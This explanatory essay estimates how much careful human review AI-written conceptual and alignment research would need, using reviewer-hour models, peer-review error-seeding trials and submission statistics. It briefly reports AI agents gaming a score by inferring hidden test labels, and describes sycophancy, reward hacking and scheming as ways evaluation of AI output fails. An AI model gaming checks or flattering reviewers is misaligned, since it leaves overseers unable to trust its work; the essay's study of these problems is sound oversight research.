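# The cost of careful human review when AI systems produce conceptual research in volume

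## What is deliberative review of AI-written conceptual research, and why is it needed?

Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle in practice, so its quality depends on its arguments. It includes most of philosophy and part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. AI systems can now write such arguments far faster than people can judge them. Deliberative review is slow, human checking that goes beyond a single quick reading by using group discussion, extended reflection or incentives for accuracy.

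Much of the need for deliberative review comes from a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, which is to have AI systems do a growing share of the alignment research while people check the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that this could go badly wrong even if no AI system sabotages the work, because the judgement that a system is safe to deploy could rest on errors that reviewers missed.

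### Arguments that no experiment settles

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual, roughly, when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

One of their examples concerns whether a claim about what ought to be the case can follow from claims about what is the case, an old problem in moral philosophy. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of her beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid and its conclusion is moral, yet both premises look like plain descriptions.

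The better reply is that the second premise, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true", has to include a moral claim for the argument to work, namely that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. A tempting but weaker reply is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports somebody's moral belief, which doesn't commit the reporter to any moral view. Three raters gave the better reply overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 out of 1, and the weaker one 0, 0 and 0.05. So people can sometimes judge an argument almost unanimously while the large question behind it remains unresolved, and Cooper and colleagues base their whole approach on that.

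The alignment example is less clear-cut. Suppose researchers find that a training technique removes deceptive behaviour from today's models, and conclude that it will do the same for a much more capable successor. Other researchers can rerun the experiments on today's models, but no one can yet test the premise that the successor will be like them in the ways that matter. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Techniques that work under those conditions may not work on models beyond human level. Researchers could test the premise by building the successor, but that would mean taking the risk that the argument was supposed to rule out.

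A laboratory can test a claim that some chemical causes cancer, and a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language) can check a mathematical theorem without anyone having to find it persuasive. Large volumes of machine-written text do much less harm in these areas than in conceptual research. Many subjects, though, contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question. Similarly, a proof assistant can confirm what follows from a formal definition of "agency", but not whether the definition captures what people meant by the word.

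### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how clearly one can tell success from failure. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

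A task is fuzzy when it is hard to specify what makes an answer correct, but fuzzy tasks can still be easy, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The trouble lies with a narrower class, hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers erred independently and at random, adding a few more would mostly cancel the errors out, but if they share a blind spot, ten reviewers may well miss what one missed. As evidence that whole fields can share one, the paper cites the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example is a slightly awkward fit for conceptual work, because an experiment did much of the correcting.

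Conceptual research and hard-to-supervise tasks overlap only partly. The Aunt Dahlia argument is conceptual, but competent readers judge it well. Drawing inferences from weak models to strong ones is more likely to be hard to supervise. So is deciding how much an indirect measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about a model's alignment, or combining many pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

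Research that makes AI systems more capable also involves fuzzy judgements. But Charlie Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that the quality of an idea in this research eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Alignment researchers often can't wait for the equivalent signal, which would be a deployed system doing harm.

The fuzzy part also can't be neatly separated from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues note that even automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another, requires someone or something to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly complains that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgement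 calls about what to plot and which patterns to flag, too many for anyone to double-check.

### Judging the work, or judging where it came from

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by asking about its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

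Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence that he was telling the truth.

Someone reading a colleague's draft usually has good grounds for thinking that the colleague was trying to get it right. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the reader has to rely more on evaluating the text itself. Carlsmith lists ways this evaluation can fail: sycophancy, where the output plays to the evaluator's biases; reward hacking, where the AI system cheats to get a good evaluation, for instance by bypassing the tests on its code; and cluelessness, where the evaluator can't tell what to make of the output. None of these requires scheming, the covert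 pursuit of a hidden goal, which he treats as a separate and worse problem.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that the apparent quality of AI outputs is improving faster than their actual quality, especially where checking is hard. He offers this as a practitioner's impression. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

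Process-focused evidence, meaning evidence about how a model produces its work, could partly substitute for checking the work directly. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't mark. They might also use transparency tools, which are meant to reveal a model's goals. Both kinds of evidence help a reviewer decide how suspicious to be, but neither settles whether a particular argument is sound, since an honest and capable author can still be wrong.

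Carlsmith compares fields by how people check their results, and conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate. In some fields, a number goes up or it doesn't, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, where he puts a lot of alignment research, the questions are fuzzier (was this a good experiment, does the hypothesis fit the data?), but experiment and mathematics keep correcting the researchers. Conceptual researchers have to think, argue and come to a view, and they don't then get to see the answer. This category depends on how results can be checked, not on the style of thought, so it excludes Einstein's relativity, an enormous conceptual breakthrough that physicists could test.

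His evidence that people are bad at this kind of checking is that disagreement in philosophy, politics and futurism is widespread and persistent, much more so than in the empirical sciences. He grants that philosophers agree a fair amount about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, and that automating research at the level of top human experts requires only agreement about quality. He still counts the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), adds that philosophy may be worse off than other conceptual fields, because moral philosophers never get the kind of feedback that forecasters can get by practising on questions whose answers are already known.

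He is still hopeful. Companies have strong commercial reasons to work on the evaluation problem, because it also hinders the automation of product design, business strategy and cancer research. Alignment researchers can also automate the experimental part of their field first, where checking is easier, and use the extra labour to test methods for evaluating the conceptual part. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI researchers at the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances, though he concedes that making the case for their safety is partly conceptual work.

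Leike, who works at an AI laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year, and he counts automated alignment research among those tasks. But researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment, and he expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that recognising good philosophy is generally easier than producing it. For example, people can see that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy without being able to match him.

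These are decent reasons to think that a competent person can judge a given piece of work, but the optimists mostly don't address how many pieces that person can judge in a week. Bowkis and colleagues expect higher volume to hurt in two ways, since more research contains more errors in total and reviewers under pressure to hurry catch fewer of them.

### Discussion, time and incentives

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including biased judgement, limited attention and throughput, and reviewers' inability to verify work beyond their expertise. The usual aids to careful review each address a different kind of failure.

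Discussion helps readers correct each other's oversights. One reader may know a counterexample, or notice a second meaning of a key term, that another has missed. When raters in Cooper and colleagues' project score the same material very differently, they talk it through, and a rater who had overlooked a possible interpretation may add a revised score. One more structured version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise over several rounds. Discussion can't, at least directly, catch a mistake that everybody in the group is prone to make.

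Reviewers need time to catch errors that get past a first reading because the argument sounds right. The complaint that Aunt Dahlia's first premise "already contains an ought" is an example. It is short and uses the right vocabulary, and seeing what is wrong with it takes a second look. Slow reflection lets a reviewer work out what else an argument would imply and compare those implications with cases where their judgement is firmer. Philosophers call the hoped-for end of this process reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith describes the process as going back and forth between general principles and intuitions about particular cases, revising either, until the two fit together as well as they can. A reviewer who tests a definition of manipulation only on the author's own examples will probably find that it works, even if it fails on others.

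Incentives are meant for flaws that a reviewer could have found but didn't, because they skimmed the middle, trusted the conclusion or decided that an objection wasn't worth the trouble. Paying reviewers for accuracy is supposed to make the effort worthwhile, but it can't supply expertise they lack. It also requires a way to measure accuracy, which is difficult when nobody knows the answer. Reviewers could be scored on whether they catch planted errors or agree with other experts, although paying for agreement may lead them to agree more without becoming more accurate.

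### Reviewer-hours, flaw rate and detection rate

All of these aids use up attention, which can be measured in reviewer-hours. A reviewer-hour is one hour of one qualified person's attention, so a one-hour meeting of four reviewers takes four reviewer-hours. The flaw rate is the share of arguments in a body of work that contain a serious error. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer notices a serious error that is present.

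Among *N* arguments with flaw rate *f*, *fN* contain a serious error. Reviewers with detection rate *d* can expect to catch *dfN* of these and miss (1 − *d*)*fN*. If they reject every argument in which they find an error and never reject a sound one (a generous assumption), the flaw rate among the arguments they accept is *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

A hypothetical example shows why both the flaw rate and the detection rate matter. If 20 of 100 arguments are flawed and reviewers detect 60% of those, they find 12 and miss 8, so about 9% of the 88 arguments they accept are flawed. But the reviewers know only that they found 12. They would also have found 12 if 40 arguments were flawed and they detected 30% of those, and then 28 of the 88 accepted arguments, nearly a third, would be flawed. A low count of discovered errors can therefore mean good work or poor review, and training on human approval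 could produce this ambiguity by removing the noticeable errors first. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors, as Carlsmith suggests doing with subtly bad philosophical arguments, and counting how many the reviewers find, though the estimate applies only to the kinds of error they thought to plant.

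## What does one careful review cost, and how much AI output could it cover?

The rating project behind the Aunt Dahlia example comes closest to directly measuring the cost of carefully reviewing conceptual arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected texts that defend positions on subjects from decision theory to politics, along with critiques that try to refute them. Experts then scored the critiques. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the dataset as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) and reports that it currently has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings.

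### An hour or two for a short objection

A rater gives each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. These include centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity and an overall score. When the position and the critique are both short, rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes. The team's earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. Many of the critiques are only a paragraph or two long, but even at 5 to 15 minutes each, 2,140 ratings take between 178 and 535 reviewer-hours.

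To see how far raters agree, the team picked 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for roughly seven to eight hours over two meetings, plus some time in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

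The meetings took 28 reviewer-hours if four people attended for seven hours, and 48 if all six attended for eight. That is 32 to 55 reviewer-minutes per critique, though the group spent an average of eight or nine minutes of meeting time on each. The 274 separate ratings added 23 to 69 hours, if each took 5 to 15 minutes. Altogether, reviewing a short critique took about one to two and a quarter reviewer-hours.

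Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of scores as a weighted average of the absolute differences, with half the weight on the overall mark. The raters' distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 for their first scores and from 0.058 to 0.069 for their final scores. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the typical distance fell by about 40%.

Some of that movement may not have needed a meeting. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked the vast majority of her scores before she saw anyone else's. On average, her first scores were 0.123 away from the final average, and her rechecked scores were 0.077 away. If rechecking took her about as long as a first rating, it added 5 to 15 minutes per critique, much less time than the meetings took.

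This comparison is weaker than it looks. Cooper could consult scores from the best AI judges while rechecking, although the raters had the impression that these added little to the benefit of looking again. The final average also includes her own final scores, which in a group of four to six people makes a rater look about a sixth to a quarter closer to the average than she is to her colleagues' average. She is also only one rater, and her error bars are wide.

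A bigger limitation is that the final average isn't a ground truth. Nobody planted flaws in the critiques, so the exercise shows how much work it takes to reach agreement but gives no detection rate. The agreement still has some value. Many of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs, and discussion brought nearly all of them to within 0.3. Raters even came to agree on the strength of one critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretation implausible, and it is hard to see how another hour would have helped.

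The material suits this question because it consists of conceptual arguments, some of them about AI safety. But a critique in the dataset usually makes only one point and comes with the text it criticizes. A serious argument that some training method will remain safe in a much stronger model might have a dozen steps, and each could attract its own critique. If reviewing each step took as long as reviewing one LMCA critique, the whole argument would take roughly 12 to 27 reviewer-hours. This is a crude extrapolation, but the figure for ordinary peer review is similar.

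### What journals spend

The usual estimate for one journal review is six hours. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) took that figure from a survey of about 3,600 reviewers. Two other surveys found a median of 5 hours and a mean of 8.5. All three figures are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate how long they work.

The paper then estimates the number of reviews. A database listed 4.7 million articles published in 2020. If 55% of the manuscripts that reach reviewers are eventually accepted, another 3.85 million were reviewed and rejected. Three reviews for each accepted manuscript (two in the first round and one in the second) and two for each rejected one make 21.8 million reviews, which take about 131 million hours. At the paper's figure for American academics' working hours, that is about 74,000 people reviewing full time for a year. The total is rough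 because the acceptance rate and the number of reviews per manuscript come from a reviewing company's general knowledge of the industry.

The total works out to about 15 reviewer-hours for each of the 8.5 million manuscripts that reached reviewers. The paper values an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, or about $415 per review, though journals rarely pay it. Aczel and colleagues describe reviewing as a case of cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper. Reading a paper carefully, like playing a string quartet, doesn't get much faster over time.

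These hours come from every academic field, and most were spent on empirical papers, where the referee also looks at data and methods. Some of that work isn't needed for a philosophy paper. But a referee normally reads alone, never meets the other referees and writes about 390 words, so the fifteen-hour figure is for ordinary review, not deliberative review.

### What the machines charge

The best-documented price for producing research with AI is for alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Over five days, the agents worked a total of 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 0 means the strong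 model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

At Aczel and colleagues' rate, an hour of an American reviewer's time costs as much as three agent-hours. The gap is probably larger for conceptual work, because the $22 price of an agent-hour includes computing for training runs, which writing an argument doesn't require.

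In the same project, Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But they had a score to help them judge the solutions. Even so, the agents found ways to cheat that nobody on the team had predicted, such as working out the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score move. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was within the noise. A later study from Anthropic extended the approach to reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy, where the researchers could again measure success on benchmarks. For a conceptual argument, the reviewer would have to judge the quality without a score.

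AI-produced mathematics is cheaper still. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. That is slightly less than the cost of three hours of an American reviewer's time. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

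OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

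Outsiders checked very little of the release in its first days. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about it has not endorsed the findings, International Business Times notes. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an anecdote from Melissa Lee, who wrote about the release for The Conversation. A senior colleague of hers picked a paper on a problem that had long interested him and found it so hard to follow that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it straight away. A badly written proof can be correct, but it takes each reader longer to check.

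The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but they reflect only the problems that one audit had found by then, so the flaw rate could be much higher. Still, mathematicians have a far easier job than reviewers of conceptual work would. OpenAI published formal versions of many of the proofs for Lean, a proof assistant. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the original problem and whether the result matters, as Mint points out, but they needn't search those proofs for sign errors. And once somebody finds a sign error, nobody disputes it. Reviewers of 722 essays on whether some kind of AI system would be trustworthy would have neither advantage, and the essays would probably cost no more to produce.

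Low production costs don't guarantee good output. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions from AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors were about the best-qualified reviewers available, and only a handful of people are that qualified for any given question.

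### How much of the growth is AI?

Journals and conferences show what happens when text becomes easier to produce but the number of readers stays the same, although other things were pushing up submissions too. The most detailed figures come from *Organization Science*, a management journal whose editors examined their own records. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan et al., 2026) reports that submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The paper calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so about half of that period falls after the launch. If AI had already raised submissions in 2023, the 42% understates the change.

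To estimate how much of the writing came from AI, the editors ran the abstracts through a detector called Pangram, which scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). The number of manuscripts scoring under 0.15, meaning little or no AI writing, fell after the launch, so the number with more AI writing rose by more than the total did.

AI may not have caused all of this growth. An author who would have submitted anyway, but now drafts with a chatbot, replaces a human-written submission with an AI-written one without adding to the total. Comparing authors under different pressures gives better evidence. At business schools that had responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts, AI-written submissions grew more after ChatGPT than at similar schools that hadn't. The editors also cite a study of preprint servers in which authors who took up AI posted 36% more papers than those who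 didn't. Neither comparison is an experiment, but together they suggest that a good part of the growth is work that wouldn't otherwise exist.

The editors' table of outcomes lists 473 manuscripts with AI scores above 70% and 2,754 with scores below 15%, all received since ChatGPT's launch. Editors rejected 69.6% of the mostly AI-written manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of the mostly human-written ones. Only 3.2% of the mostly AI-written manuscripts were invited to revise and resubmit, compared with 11.9% of the mostly human-written ones. Among manuscripts that were either rejected or invited to resubmit after review, about 15% of the mostly AI-written ones and 23% of the mostly human-written ones received an invitation.

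So the editors' first look kept many weak manuscripts away from reviewers, but reviewers still got less for their time from the ones that went through. Suppose an author can write four AI manuscripts in the time that one used to take, and that both kinds keep doing as well as they do now. The four AI manuscripts would bring 0.13 invitations on average and the single human one 0.12, so the author would have a slight incentive to use AI. But an average of 1.2 manuscripts would reach reviewers instead of 0.56, so the journal would do about twice the reviewing for about the same number of promising papers.

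The lower success rate may have more to do with who uses AI than with what AI does to a paper. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The detector also assesses only the writing, so it misses AI-generated ideas that a person has written up. The findings may not fully apply to conceptual work, since most management papers rest on data. But the AI scores in the full manuscripts were highest in the sections that are mainly prose, including the theory section, and those sections are the most like a philosophy paper.

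The numbers are larger elsewhere, and the causes are harder to separate. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about double the previous year's number. Much of this growth would have happened without any machine-written text, because AI research has been attracting more people and money for years.

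Josh Dahl, who manages the manuscript platform ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. Submissions to journals that receive fewer than 15 a quarter grew by 81%. Between 2022 and 2025, rejections without review rose 72% while decisions overall rose 43%. Dahl says that low-effort AI papers would produce this pattern, but so would researchers in growing fields finding new places to publish.

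Philosophy would be the most relevant field, but it has the thinnest evidence. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, has published an editor's account of receiving a double-digit number of submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content, and a guest post arguing that philosophers now make substantial use of AI in their papers. It has also reported that the journal *Utilitas* temporarily stopped taking submissions, but journals had backlogs before chatbots, so the pause alone is weak evidence about AI. Daily Nous itself says it isn't clear how much AI-written work philosophy journals receive overall.

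### Ten reviewers and a thousand arguments

A small model helps to compare the two sides. Suppose *R* reviewers each give *h* hours a week. For every argument, *k* of them read it separately for *r* hours and then meet for *m* hours. One argument then costs *k*(*r* + *m*) reviewer-hours, and the review capacity of the whole group, in arguments per week, is

*C* = *Rh* / [*k*(*r* + *m*)].

A group of ten reviewers with ten hours a week each has 100 reviewer-hours a week. If three of them read an argument for two hours each and then meet for one, the review takes nine reviewer-hours, so the group can cover about 11 arguments a week. If AI systems write 1,000 in that time, the group can review about 1% of them.

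Nine hours is a fairly modest allowance. It is several times as long as one LMCA critique takes, but well below the 15 hours that journals spend on a manuscript. The supply estimate of 1,000 a week is not extravagant either. If each took three hours of machine time, as OpenAI's mathematics results did, 18 systems running around the clock would produce that many.

The next table varies the assumptions one or two at a time.

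| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours per argument | Arguments per week | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, ten hours a week; three read for two hours, then meet for one | 9 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Same, without the meeting | 6 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Same, but each reader takes six hours before the meeting | 21 | 5 | 0.5% |
| One reader for two hours, no meeting | 2 | 50 | 5% |
| One reader for 15 minutes, no meeting | 0.25 | 400 | 40% |
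| First arrangement, reviewers working 40 hours a week | 9 | 44 | 4.4% |
| First arrangement, with 100 reviewers | 9 | 111 | 11% |

Since everything in the formula multiplies or divides, changes can be combined. Ten full-time reviewers who each read alone for two hours per argument would cover 200 arguments a week, or 20%, but without the discussion. The only row that covers close to half of the output allows 15 minutes per argument, which is the upper end of what an LMCA rater needs for a short objection and too little for a careful reading of anything longer.

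A quick human rejection stage helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reader spends ten minutes on each argument and rejects 70%, about the rate at which *Organization Science* editors reject mostly AI-written manuscripts. The average time per argument falls from nine reviewer-hours to just under three, and capacity rises to 35 arguments a week, or 3.5% of the output. This also assumes that the reader never discards a good argument or passes over an important one.

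The amount of AI output affects coverage as much as anything on the reviewers' side. If AI systems wrote only 100 arguments a week, the original group would cover 11% of them. If half of the 1,000 arguments were near-copies of each other, there would be less to review, although someone would first have to notice the duplicates. If output doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, the share they can read halves.

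Unread arguments also pile up. If *A* arguments arrive each week and reviewers finish *C*, a backlog that starts at zero reaches *n*(*A* − *C*) after *n* weeks, and it grows without limit when *A* is greater than *C*. With 1,000 arrivals a week, the queue grows by 989 a week and passes 51,000 within a year. Even a small excess leads to long waits. With 12 arrivals a week against a capacity of 11.1, about 46 arguments are waiting after a year, and a new one has to wait four weeks. After ten years, a new one has to wait 42 weeks. A burst of extra reviewing shortens the queue for a while, but it grows again if arrivals still exceed capacity afterward.

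A team running just below capacity also builds up a backlog, because arguments arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and reviewing times both vary at random, a team that is busy 90% of the time has an average of nine arguments waiting or under review, and one that is busy 99% of the time has 99. Reviewers therefore need some slack to return verdicts promptly, so the first row's figure of 11 arguments a week is slightly optimistic.

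OpenAI's mathematics release contained 722 papers. At nine reviewer-hours each, they would take 6,498 hours to review, which would occupy the ten reviewers for 65 weeks even if nothing else arrived. Nine hours would be far too short for many of these papers, since specialists usually need months or years to accept a major result. Reviewers would need less time for the parts that Lean has already checked, but nothing would similarly shorten the review of conceptual arguments.

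Reviewing all 1,000 arguments a week at nine hours each takes 9,000 reviewer-hours. At Aczel and colleagues' American rate, this costs about $620,000 a week, or $32 million a year. A large AI company could pay that, but finding the people looks harder, because the work would take 900 qualified reviewers at ten hours a week each, or 225 working full time.

Some fields can recruit that many readers. The AI conference that Verma describes tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people in a year, faster than its submissions grew. But it draws on an enormous field, and a larger committee may well include many people with less experience. The LMCA test, which used material much closer to conceptual research, had six raters.

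Counting reviewers or completed reviews can also overstate how much human attention is available. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, a summary of the *Organization Science* study, says that more than 30% of the journal's reviews now involve some AI. When a reviewer hands the reading to a chatbot, the journal still records a review, but the paper has received less than the six hours of human attention that the usual estimate assumes.

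## Does group discussion find more flaws per hour than separate reading?

When three people read an argument for two hours each and then meet for an hour, the meeting takes up a third of the nine reviewer-hours. Those three hours would be enough for one and a half more people to read the argument alone. Which use of the time finds more flaws depends on how much a single reader misses. Medical journals have measured this with seeded flaws, which are errors that researchers plant in a manuscript to see how many the reviewers find.

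### What one reader finds

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted, then sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average.

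A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 reviewers and sent them three papers several months apart, each with nine major and five minor errors. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. Reviewers trained by a one-day workshop or a self-study package found about three errors in the next paper, against 2.13 for the untrained group, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. A Cochrane review of ten studies of reviewer training concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

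These rates may understate what the reviewers could have found. The papers were bad enough to reject, and a reviewer who has found two fatal problems has little reason to look for a third. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping early can't be the only reason reviewers missed errors.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis, gives average reviewing times of 109 to 117 minutes for the BMJ trial. That works out to around one and a half major errors found per reviewer-hour. The rate could easily be lower for conceptual arguments. Someone reviewing a clinical trial has standard questions to ask, such as how the patients were randomised, but there is no similar list for an essay on whether an AI system has goals. The 30% detection rate used below comes from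 medicine, so it serves mainly to show how the arithmetic works.

### Adding more readers

Suppose that each reader has a probability *d* of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. All *k* readers miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*, so at least one of them finds it with probability

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

With *d* = 0.3, three readers find 66% of flaws, eight find 94%, and it takes nine to pass 95%. Each new reader adds less than the one before, because other readers have already found more of the same flaws. The third reader adds 15 percentage points, and the ninth adds less than two.

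The assumption that reviewers err independently is weak, because those who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a quarter of all flaws are invisible to everybody and each reader finds 40% of the rest. One reader finds 30% of all flaws, but no number of readers can find more than 75%. If half of the flaws are invisible and each reader finds 60% of the others, one reader still finds 30%, but the limit falls to 50%.

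| Readers | Independent | A quarter of flaws invisible to all | Half of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 49% |
| 9 | 96% | 74% | 50% |

A review team can't work out which column it is in from a single reader's detection rate. But the BMJ data suggest that the independent column is too optimistic, because some errors were much easier to find than others, and extra readers mostly find the easy ones again. Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often, and more than 60% of those who rejected the papers noticed it. Since the average detection rate was about 30%, the rates for many of the other errors must have been well below that.

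Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about failures of peer review, reports that reviewers found a mean of 2.58 errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding every error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably better than others, or tried harder, and choosing three good reviewers may matter more than adding a fourth.

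Readers with different training can partly remedy shared blind spots. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials in which a journal added a statistical reviewer, and the final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Checklists had no such effect. Another option is to give similar readers different jobs. In an experiment on software requirements by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), inspectors who each looked for a particular class of fault found more faults than inspectors with a general checklist, and did no worse on faults outside their class. For a conceptual argument, one reader might look for counterexamples while another checks whether the key terms keep their meaning throughout.

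### When only one reader sees the flaw

The formula counts a flaw as found if any reader notices it, but a team benefits only if it believes that reader. With three independent readers and a 30% detection rate, the chance that at least one notices a flaw is 66%, but the chance that two or more do is 22%. A team that goes by majority vote would therefore do worse than a single reader. Averaging the scores has a similar problem, because two satisfied readers dilute the third's objection.

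The opposite rule, rejecting an argument whenever anybody objects, keeps the full 66% but also rejects sound arguments. If each reader wrongly objects to 5% of sound arguments, at least one of three independent readers will object to 14% of them. Somebody has to decide which objections are right, and this is the best reason to expect discussion to help.

### When the right answer can be shown

The most impressive results for group discussion come from a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are, say, E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number on the back of the E or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule.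 Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

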